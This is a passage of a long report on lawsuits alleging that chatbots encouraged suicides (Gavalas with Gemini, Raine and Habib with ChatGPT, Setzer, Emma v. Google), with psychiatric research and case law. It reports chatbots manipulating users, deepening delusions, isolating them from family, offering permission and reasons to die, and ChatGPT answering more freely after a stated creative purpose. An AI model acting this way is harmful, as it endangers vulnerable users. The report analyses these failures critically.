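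If that exchange was still in the model's input, there was enough context to interpret "home" as death. Chat services often drop or shorten older messages, and the published excerpts don't show whether that happened here. Either way, the character objected when Setzer spoke plainly about suicide but encouraged him when he used the gentler word "home", while a person who remembered the first conversation would have asked what he meant.

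Character.AI said it would fight the lawsuit and had measures to prevent conversations about self-harm, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The companies settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026. *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability.

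### How Gemini became Xia

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he started talking to Google's Gemini. His father, Joel, found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages, and sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026. The complaint quotes only excerpts from the logs. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) also draws on transcripts that The Wall Street Journal reviewed.

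Gavalas helped run his father's debt-relief business, and his father didn't know of him having any mental health problems. Gavalas was going through a divorce and had stopped paying his mortgage. Chow (2026), in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, adds that he faced a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty.

At first Gavalas asked Gemini about shopping, writing and travel. On 12 August he switched on Gemini Live, a voice mode designed to respond to the emotion in a speaker's voice, and that night he told it that it was "way too real". The next day Gemini began to remember past conversations automatically. Two days later he upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. After that, the complaint alleges, the chatbot took on a persona he had not requested, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*.

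The transcripts suggest a more gradual start. Gavalas told Gemini about problems with his wife and it responded sympathetically, and soon they were discussing whether an AI could be sentient. Lu and colleagues saw other models drift away from their Assistant character during both emotional disclosure and philosophical talk about AI. Gavalas named the chatbot Xia. By September it was calling him its husband, and he believed that it was conscious and that he had been chosen to free it from captivity.

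Gavalas had asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing. Chow reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Dissociation is a psychiatric term for feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings, so Gemini was treating his sensible attempt to check what was real as a symptom.

### From failed missions to a countdown

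Gemini told Gavalas that Xia needed a body. On 29 September it allegedly sent him, armed, to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and destroy the truck and any witnesses. No truck came. Two days later it sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code failed, Gemini said the mission had been compromised and told him to withdraw.

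Gemini had already told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him, so each failed prediction became more evidence of an enemy rather than a reason to doubt the story. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, points out that the addresses were real. If Gavalas had found an empty lot, he might have realised that the plot was invented, but he found the building that Gemini had described.

After the second failure, Gemini told Gavalas that he would have to become digital because it could not become physical. According to the complaint, it called his death "transference" and said that he was "choosing to arrive". The story had placed two lovers in different worlds and ruled out one way of uniting them. Many novelists would have thought of the other way, but Gavalas was both the reader and the character who would have to die.

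Gavalas objected several times. He wrote that he was terrified and afraid to die, and the complaint quotes Gemini as answering that they would be scared together. That reply might comfort a frightened person, but it also assumed the plan would go ahead, and so treated his fear as something for the couple to get through rather than a reason to stop.

Gavalas also worried about what his death would do to his family. In the transcript, Gemini agreed that they would have no way to understand it, then suggested that he leave notes and videos saying he had found a new purpose. This response treated their grief as a problem he could solve by explaining himself in a letter. Clinicians consider farewell letters a warning sign of suicide. Writing them also gave him a practical task that moved the plan forward while he still had doubts.

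*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a phrase as part of a suicide note that Gemini had drafted. But in the longer passage that Jargon quotes, Gemini offers nearly the same words as an example of an explanation that would be cruel to Gavalas's family. The longer version is less damning on that point, though Gemini then still suggested that he say goodbye.

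On 2 October Gemini started a countdown. The deadline existed only because the chatbot had announced it, and nothing would have happened if Gavalas had let it pass. The followers of Heaven's Gate, by contrast, had a deadline set by a real comet, which would leave whether or not they acted. According to the complaint, Gemini encouraged Gavalas at each stage and then described his death in the third person, using his full name, as if he were a character in a novel.

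### What the story shares with apocalyptic groups

All eight features that recur in accounts of Heaven's Gate, Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple and Shakahola have some counterpart in Gavalas's case. The word "vessel" in the table comes from Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, and the other details come from Jargon, Chow and the Miami Herald.

| Feature | In the groups | In Gavalas's conversations |
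|---|---|---|
| A new word for death | Graduation, transit | "Transference" |
| Contempt for the body | A vehicle for the mind | A "vessel" that had served its purpose |
| A destination | The Next Level, heaven | A digital world |
| A deadline | A comet, a date for the end of the world | A countdown |
| A loved one who is waiting | Nettles, children who had died first | Xia |
| Isolation from dissent | Bans on news and outside ties | A claim that his father was a foreign agent |
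| Constant repetition | Daily rules and reports | Roughly 30 printed pages of chat a day |
| An authority with an answer to every doubt | Applewhite, Jones, Mackenzie | A chatbot that called his doubt a symptom |

The conversations also had both conditions that Wessinger thinks make such groups dangerous: a sense of persecution and a goal that was becoming harder to reach.

Gavalas's case differs from Heaven's Gate in other ways. He had no fellow believers to reinforce his conviction or to be disappointed if he backed out. Members of Heaven's Gate had also seen most of their companions leave the group and go on living, while Gavalas had no such examples. Unless he confided in someone outside the conversation, he could test the story only by asking the chatbot that was generating it.

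There was no human leader either. Applewhite was ill, had a reputation and a following to protect, and died with the others. Gemini had nothing to gain or lose, and no published evidence suggests that anyone at Google intended the story to go this way. Gemini also told Gavalas several times that the story was fiction, which no leader of these groups is known to have done. Google can retrain or withdraw a model for every user at once.

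Gavalas's story also had no settled doctrine. Heaven's Gate changed its teaching slowly enough for members to compare the new version with the old, whereas his story went from finding a body for Xia to abandoning his own within about three days. A worried relative can recognise and argue with a doctrine that was written down in advance. Gavalas's father remembers him saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which seemed odd but not alarming.

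The promised destination was also different. Nettles had been a living person, and her followers already believed in a place where the dead go on existing. Xia existed for Gavalas only in the conversation, which his death would end. The promise of union therefore depended entirely on the claim that his mind would be transferred, and the only evidence for that was the chatbot's statements.

### Why the crisis messages did not end the story

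In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathies and acknowledges that its models are "not perfect". It says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that in this case Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". Google also told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play.

Joel Gavalas's lawyers say that Google's systems flagged his son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, and that the company never restricted the account. But the complaint states that "no self-harm detection was triggered", according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

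These statements could all be true, even though they seem to conflict, because a chat service can have several separate safeguards. The model can include a hotline number in a reply. Another program can label a message as sensitive and store the label. A third system can end the chat, lock the account or alert an employee. The first two can work every time while the third never acts. O'Brien reports that Edelson does not know whether the most alarming conversations reached Google's human reviewers. Google's internal records could show what the 38 flags were for and what they were supposed to trigger.

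The transcripts support part of each side's account. Jargon found that Gemini said several times that it was a large language model engaged in role-play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. Gemini called Gavalas's death "the finish line" earlier on the day of their final conversation. In that conversation, it told him to seek help and directed him to a hotline a couple of times.

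Giving a frightened person a hotline number can save a life, and the model should do it. But calling means leaving the conversation to talk to a stranger, and if the model writes its next message as Xia, the user again has a reason to stay. The model is then continuing a love story in which the hotline takes up a few lines out of thousands, and nothing requires it to check whether he called.

The story also gave Gavalas a way to dismiss Gemini's disclaimers. In it, Google was holding a conscious being captive, so he could take a statement that Gemini was only a language model as something Google had made her say. Gemini had even described Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the cause of Gavalas's pain. No published message shows that he read the disclaimers this way.

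Once Gavalas mentioned dying, Gemini would have had to stop playing Xia permanently. It could have kept the persona out of its memory and asked him directly whether he was thinking of killing himself and who could come over. Losing Xia suddenly might have distressed him, so Gemini would also have had to stay in the conversation and explain what it was doing, rather than give a disclaimer and leave him alone with the story.

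Google also pointed to an outside evaluation of how models handle self-harm. Angelo reports that only Gemini 3 passed all the critical tests. This is evidence of progress in a later model, but it can't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved after weeks of voice conversations with Gavalas.

### What psychiatrists say about chatbots and delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, and that others in their culture do not share. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. For example, patients have described messages sent to them through radios and televisions. Unlike those devices, a chatbot replies to the person, and its replies can add to the delusion.

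*Delusions by Design?* (Morrin and colleagues, 2025), a review led from King's College London, found three recurring themes in early reports of delusions involving AI: a spiritual awakening or special mission, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romantic bond with the AI. All three occur in Gavalas's case. The reports described little sign of the hallucinations and disordered thinking that often accompany delusions in long-term psychotic illness. But most were press accounts, and journalists rarely have access to a full medical history.

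Psychiatrists in San Francisco had better records for one patient, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot (Pierre and colleagues, *"You're Not Crazy"*, 2025). The chatbot at first warned her that this was impossible, but then began to encourage her search and told her she was not crazy. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and had barely slept. She recovered in hospital but later relapsed, again after poor sleep and heavy chatbot use. Her psychosis might have resulted from any one of these factors or from all of them together.

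Counts of such cases are still rough. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen who seemed to have been harmed by using chatbots, most often because the chatbots reinforced their delusions. The researchers could find only cases that staff had recorded, so they probably missed many. They also found patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed to help.

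Gavalas's use of voice and the length of his conversations have drawn particular attention. Researchers in Germany and Denmark, whose paper Jargon cites, suggest that voice may further blur the boundary between people and chatbots. This is still a theory, though Gavalas's remark on the first night fits it. OpenAI had already said that long conversations could weaken safeguards. The Wall Street Journal found this pattern in Gemini as well as ChatGPT, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, told Chow that Gemini's new automatic memory may have been a factor in Gavalas's case.

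None of this shows that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. People who are becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from others and turn to a chatbot more, so heavy use can be an early sign of illness as well as a possible cause. The complaint describes Gavalas as psychotic, but nobody can diagnose him from excerpts, and his divorce and criminal case would have strained anyone.

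The research is more useful as a guide to what a chatbot should say. Clinicians generally neither endorse a delusion nor try to argue the patient out of it. They ask how the belief affects the person, pay attention to fear and lost sleep, and involve family where they can. Gemini alternated between elaborating on the belief and flatly contradicting it, and it gave Gavalas reasons to distrust his father. Its best opportunity to help probably came in August, when he asked whether this was role-play. A truthful yes would have supported his ability to question his own unusual beliefs, which psychiatrists call insight, weeks before the missions began.

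### Where the lawsuit stands

Joel Gavalas is suing Google in federal court in San Jose for wrongful death and defective design. He alleges that Google built Gemini to "never break character" and to treat distress as a storytelling opportunity. Gemini did break character in the transcripts, which contradicts the first allegation if taken literally. The transcripts are consistent with a narrower claim, that Gemini did not stay out of character when Jonathan's life depended on it.

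Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google argued in July 2026 that nobody can sue over a "hazard" consisting of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, and that the US Constitution protects such exchanges as speech. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling. In November, another lawsuit over Gemini reached federal court in California. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege that the chatbot on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop coached her in planning suicide.

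CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* lists some of the changes Joel Gavalas wants the court to order: Gemini would have to end conversations involving self-harm, refer suicidal users to crisis services, and stop presenting itself as sentient. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has since redesigned the feature that directs Gemini users to a hotline. But Google says Gemini had already referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. The ban on claims of sentience would have changed more, because the story of freeing and joining Xia depended on Xia being conscious.

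## Adam Raine and Mathias Habib: reasons for dying given in conversation

Adam Raine died at 16 and Mathias Habib at 15. Their families allege that ChatGPT gave the teenagers reasons to die in conversations about family, the meaning of life and ancient philosophy. Neither case involved a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

### What Raine said was keeping him alive

Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes his conversations from that period. At one point he told ChatGPT that he saw life as meaningless and asked what that philosophy was called. It named absurdism and existential nihilism, explained that people who hold such views can still choose how to live, and asked what mattered to him. He said he lived for his family and wanted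 to see how their lives unfolded.

ChatGPT's reply in this exchange was accurate and drew out something a counsellor would have been glad to hear, though the complaint treats the exchange as a step towards Raine's death. In March 2025 Raine said that fear of the afterlife and a little remaining hope also held him back. Because that fear was a deterrent, a story that made the afterlife welcoming could have done him particular harm. ChatGPT again gave one good answer, telling him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

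Other replies allegedly weakened Raine's ties to the people he was living for. ChatGPT told him that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it said it would be wise not to open up to her for now. When he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, it urged him not to.

By 6 April, Adam Raine had told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. That day, the complaint alleges, it discussed the aesthetics of his death and praised his plan as if it were the ending of a story. The next day he called his death inevitable, but also said he wanted to go to the first day of school and see if anything changed. ChatGPT called the idea "symbolic" and wrote as though his death were already settled, where a counsellor would have asked what he hoped might change.

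Shortly before he died, Raine told ChatGPT he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. (The complaint gives two dates for this message, 10 April and five days before his death.) ChatGPT replied that they would carry the loss for the rest of their lives, but that he did not owe them, or anyone, his survival. It described his wish to spare them guilt as love and offered to help him write them a letter.

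This reply undercut the main reason Raine had given for living, which was his family, even though easing someone's guilt is often kind and a therapist might well tell a teenager that he isn't responsible for his parents' happiness. Raine's worry about his parents was also a good opportunity to involve them that night.

The complaint also says that ChatGPT gave him practical information about suicide, and that it answered more freely once he stated a creative purpose.

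### OpenAI's response

Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI denied liability in a court filing and blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. The company cited terms of use that prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibit anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. It also invoked Section 230, a US law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post.

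OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, and that the company's response includes "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and life circumstances. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

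More context could considerably change how ChatGPT's replies look, especially how often it urged him to get help. Even according to the complaint, ChatGPT answered his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out, and the German broadcaster DW reports that it suggested professional help a few times. It is harder to imagine a context in which offering to help with a farewell letter was a good reply to a 16-year-old who had described several suicide attempts.

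The misuse argument is about legal responsibility and does little to defend the replies. The people most likely to break a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide are those who most need a safe answer. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Raine was 16.

### Habib's conversations about philosophy

Habib lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, and was the youngest of five siblings. KQED describes him as religious, bad at lying and the peacemaker among his friends. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father, Charbel, told The San Francisco Focal that the family had thought he was safe. He died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawsuit is one of 13 against OpenAI over two days that October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

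Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. It says ChatGPT led him, without being asked, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

According to The Focal's account of the lawsuit, the conversations changed after Habib mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas of its own. Habib's father says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term usually translated as flourishing or happiness) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

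In late March, Habib asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient figures such as Seneca, another Stoic. On 22 April it allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

If the lawsuit's dates are right, these last exchanges took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the problem was not limited to that model.

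### Where the argument fails

Public accounts from Habib's father and lawyers suggest an argument with five steps. Few of the messages are public, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT stated all five steps or Habib connected some of them himself. The argument fails at the third step, and the last two steps are also flawed.

1. A good life is one in which a person flourishes.
2. Society causes people of good character to suffer.
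3. A person of good character will therefore always suffer.
4. Someone who suffers like this cannot flourish, so no good life is possible for them.
5. Death would end the suffering, so death is freedom.

Most ancient Greek philosophers would have accepted the first step. The second is sometimes true of some people, since honest and sensitive teenagers do get hurt. The third treats it as always true of Habib. At 15, he had seen very little of the world, and his friends relied on him to make peace between them. Unkind classmates can be a reason to find other company, but they are not evidence of how everyone he would meet in the next sixty years would treat him.

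The fourth step assumes that a person who suffers cannot also flourish. Many people who have grieved, been ill or been treated badly also have close friendships and work they care about, often at the same time. The fifth step would not follow even if the others were true. Only a living person can enjoy freedom or the quiet that Gordon and ChatGPT described, and death would also take away every good thing still to come.

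Aristotle's account of eudaimonia, or flourishing, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* contradicts much of this argument. He defines it as activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. A painful year does not rule it out, because it consists in how a person lives. Aristotle admits that great misfortunes can damage it, but says that good character still shows in how someone bears them. He also thinks that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good, so other people are part of flourishing.

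Aristotle says that a boy cannot yet be called eudaimon, or flourishing, and that people who call him so are expressing their hopes for him. By that standard, nobody could have judged when Habib was 15 that he would never flourish.

Marcus Aurelius doesn't support the argument either. In his *Meditations* he tells himself each morning to expect meddling and ungrateful people, then reminds himself that they cannot harm his character and that human beings are made to work together. Some Stoics did think suicide was justified in certain circumstances, and a truthful history of Stoicism includes that. But Seneca died because the emperor Nero ordered him to, and treating his death as an example of Stoic style hides that.

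### How a teacher would handle pessimism

Philosophical pessimism is the view that life contains more suffering than good, or that it would be better not to have been born. Teenagers can study it safely, partly because the best-known authors don't reach the conclusion that Habib apparently did. Schopenhauer thought life was mostly suffering but rejected suicide as a solution. Albert Camus, the writer most closely associated with the absurdism that ChatGPT named to Raine, argued that a life without ultimate meaning is still worth living. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but that ending a life requires much stronger grounds than not starting one.

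A teacher would assign these authors along with their critics and ask the pupil which premise is weakest. Classmates would disagree, and the lesson would end at a set time. In a private chat, the pupil hears only from the model. If it plays a mentor who agrees with him, he may never hear the obvious objections, and the conversation can go on until he is exhausted.

A teacher who knows the class can also notice when a pupil discussing Schopenhauer goes from saying "life is suffering" to "my life is suffering". The teacher would then put the book away, ask him directly whether he was thinking about suicide, and bring in his parents or a school counsellor.

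A chat model can present the objections and ask the same direct question, but it has less information because it cannot see the pupil's face or remember how he seemed last term. The missing information matters more with a 15-year-old than with an adult philosophy student, and AI companies have separate rules for users under 18.

### Permission, a reason and a plan

A conversation can contribute to a suicide by giving a person permission, a reason or a plan. Permission removes an objection to dying, such as a duty to one's family. A reason makes dying seem worthwhile. A plan settles practical matters such as the method, the time or what to leave behind. The two lawsuits allege all three.

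| | Raine | Habib |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | He did not owe anyone his survival | Admired philosophers had died by suicide |
| A reason | His death would be symbolic | Death was freedom from suffering |
| A plan | Practical information and help with a letter | Help with posts to appear after his death |

Giving someone permission or reasons to die can do harm even without a plan, because many suicidal people are ambivalent. Someone may already know of a method and stay alive for years because of a child, a religious belief or the hope that things will improve. Taking away one of those protections, or offering a personalised rationale for dying, can increase the danger without adding any practical information.

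The effects may also outlast an acute crisis. Someone who has come to believe that no good life is possible for them may still believe it the next morning, and when the next crisis comes. This is an inference from what clinicians know about ambivalence. The contagion studies did not test it, and their strongest evidence concerns details of methods.

Whether giving someone permission to die is harmful depends on the person's circumstances as well as the words used. Families sometimes tell a dying relative that it is all right to let go, and hospice staff may encourage this. The same words are dangerous when said to a physically healthy 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis.

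### What a filter can miss

OpenAI's moderation system scores each message for how likely it is to involve self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. A company that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of the flagged messages. The family alleges that no effective action followed, although the system had detected the danger many times.

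A moderation filter allegedly gave the last image Raine uploaded, hours before he died, a score of 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint argues that months of earlier messages made the image's meaning clear, but a filter that scores each item separately cannot use those messages.

Permission to die is harder to detect than a request for a method. A sentence telling someone that he doesn't owe anybody anything doesn't mention self-harm, and could also be about declining a dinner invitation. Thirty-two mentions of flourishing look like a student's homework. A filter that searched for such words would flag most ethics classes and still miss the same argument in plainer language.

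Counting explicit words can also make a chatbot's conduct look worse than it was. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. But a chatbot that kept urging him to call a suicide helpline would also have a high count.

A system that followed the whole conversation could check whether general claims had turned into claims about the user and whether the user's reasons for living were disappearing from the discussion. The complaint says OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations for such signs.

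Habib's question in late March, about four weeks before he died, should have been easy to detect. By then, though, he may already have accepted most of the argument. A helpline number would have been necessary, but it would not have addressed what was wrong with the reasoning.

### What remains unknown about cause

Raine had recently lost his grandmother and his dog. He told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, before ChatGPT existed. The chatbot therefore cannot have started his suicidal thoughts, though it may have made them worse or made him more likely to act on them.

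Nobody knew of any earlier problem in Habib's case, which may make it look clearer, but relatives and police can find only what a person has shown or left behind, and teenagers often hide distress. A boy who was already unhappy might also have been drawn to bleak philosophy and steered the conversation towards it. His complete chat history could show who introduced each idea and whether ChatGPT ever objected, but not why the argument persuaded him when similar ideas do not persuade most teenagers who meet them.

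OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement because early court filings often leave out many relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the caution is justified on the question of cause. No trial has yet tested either family's account, and even a verdict against OpenAI would not mean that a chatbot was the only cause of a boy's death.

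## What the law forbids: encouraging a person and publishing a story

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for either boy's death, but judges have ruled for decades on words that preceded a suicide. In the United States, they have generally protected works offered to the public but have sometimes allowed punishment for words aimed at one person. A chatbot's story resembles both, because a company offers one model to millions of people and the model writes for each of them separately.

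### A song that anyone could buy

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems, died by suicide in 1984 after listening for hours to albums by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. His family sued Osbourne and CBS over songs including "Suicide Solution". They said the songs presented suicide as acceptable and even desirable, and that Osbourne often addressed troubled young fans as "you".

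The California Court of Appeal assumed that all this was true and still ruled against the family. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.*, Justice Croskey (1988) applied the US Supreme Court's test for incitement, a narrow category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The family had to show that Osbourne intended the music to cause listeners' imminent suicide and that it was likely to do so. The lyrics contained no command to do anything at any particular time. Croskey added that reasonable people do not take lyrics as literal commands, and that artists are free to express the view that suicide is an acceptable choice.

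The family's negligence claim also failed, for reasons that matter more for chatbots because they interact with particular users by design. Croskey held that performers have no duty to restrict their work to protect emotionally troubled listeners. An earlier court had held a radio station liable after its live announcements sent teenage drivers racing to find a disc jockey and another motorist died. But Osbourne had recorded his songs years before, and there was "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

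Other courts agreed about Osbourne, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court left in place the dismissal of two more families' lawsuits over the same song, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, lists similar rulings about children who imitated something in a television show or magazine. A published novel that presents death as a homecoming would almost certainly have the same protection.

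### Messages to one person

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed online as a suicidal young nurse and befriended people on suicide websites. He encouraged a 32-year-old man in England and a 19-year-old woman in Canada to end their lives, falsely promising that he would die too. Both died by suicide. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, and a trial court convicted him of advising and encouraging both suicides.

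Justice Anderson wrote the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which reversed the convictions. The incitement exception covers only speech that urges people to break the law, and suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law restricting protected speech to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn to serve it. The court found that preserving life was clearly a compelling interest, but that "advise" and "encourage" were too broad because they could cover someone who merely expressed support for suicide in a discussion.

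The court upheld the ban on assisting, which it defined as giving a particular person what they need to die by suicide. This can include instructions. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted in this sense. One justice objected that words alone should never count as assistance. In 2016 a lower Minnesota court upheld the ban again, in a case against a right-to-die organisation that had given its members guidance (Smith, *State v. Final Exit Network, Inc*, 2016).

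A conversation can give a person permission, reasons and plans for suicide, but Minnesota's surviving ban clearly covers only the plans. Someone who persuades a stranger that death is a reunion, but offers no practical help, may not be committing a crime there.

Massachusetts courts went further in the case of Michelle Carter, who was 17 when her boyfriend, 18-year-old Conrad Roy, died by suicide in 2014. She urged him at first to get treatment, but later she helped him plan his suicide, played down his fears about how his death would affect his family, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it. On the night he died, he broke off the attempt. The trial judge found that she told him by phone to resume it and then did nothing to save him.

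The state's highest court upheld Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, Justice Kafker (2019) wrote that the crime consists of wanton or reckless pressure on a vulnerable person that overpowers their will to live and causes their death. It was enough that Carter knew of the grave danger and went ahead; prosecutors did not have to prove that she wanted Roy to die. Kafker reasoned that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were integral to a crime.

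The ruling does not restrict general discussion of suicide or euthanasia, or talks between a terminally ill adult and a doctor, relative or friend about the end of life. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, still thinks it goes too far. In *The First Amendment and Speech Urging Suicide*, he argues that courts should apply the incitement test in such cases, which would require proof of intent.

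In English law, the Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of suicide but made it an offence to help someone else die by suicide. Since Parliament amended the Act in 2009, the offence has covered any act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, if the person doing it intends that effect. A person can be guilty even if nobody dies and they had no specific person in mind, so a post on a public website can qualify. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

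| Rule | Whom the words must be aimed at | What the speaker must intend or know | What the words must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, as applied in *McCollum* | Anyone | Intend imminent suicide | Be likely to cause it |
| Minnesota's ban on assisting | A particular person | Intend to assist | Supply what the person needs |
| Massachusetts manslaughter, as applied in *Carter* | A vulnerable person | Disregard a grave danger | Overpower the will to live and cause death |
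| England's Suicide Act | Anyone | Intend to encourage or assist | Be capable of doing so |

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied on the Osbourne case when Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what its characters write.

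In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case proceed. Courthouse News quotes her finding that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway wrote that the company could not simply compare chatbots with songs or games, but had to show how they were alike in the ways that matter. Middle Tennessee State University, which hosts a First Amendment encyclopedia, reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", but let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

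Conway also accepted that the case could be about a product. The law firm Winston & Strawn's commentary *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes her view that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google, which Garcia had also sued, strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

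AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision a mistake, and FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that the decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, took the other side, arguing that a language model's output should not count as speech because the model has no intent and nothing to express. That argument leaves out the reader. A person who asks for a story about a dead parent, or a novelist who asks for a bleak final chapter, has an interest in reading it whoever or whatever wrote it.

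The companies settled the case in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could consider any of this. They did not disclose the terms, according to *Teen Suicides, Deepfake Nudes Raise Questions About California's New AI Law* (Tian, 2026). The trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

### California's law and Emma v. Google

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243* that the law applies to AI systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals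 they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A count of referrals is a weak measure of safety. Google says that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a hotline many times, and each referral would have counted even though the story continued. The law also requires operators to prevent suicide content and makes no separate provision for fiction, so a cautious operator might block a novelist's chapter along with a user's farewell.

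The law is only months old, and there is already a question about which chatbots it covers. In *Emma v. Google*, the November 2026 case over Gemini on a school laptop, the 13-year-old's parents also allege that the chatbot convinced her she had severe psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress and helped her plan her funeral. She survived. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says she came across Google's AI Mode during an ordinary search and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. The school's separate monitoring software sent the alert that led adults to intervene, and it reached a counsellor who had left nine months earlier.

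One of the family's claims is that Google violated the companion chatbot law. Google could answer that AI Mode is part of a search engine, and a California Legislature analysis from September 2025 contrasted companion apps with "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini". But ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) points out that the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. A child who writes thousands of messages a month to AI Mode may well be using it as a companion. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) found no response from Google in the documents it reviewed, and no court had ruled on the claims by 6 November.

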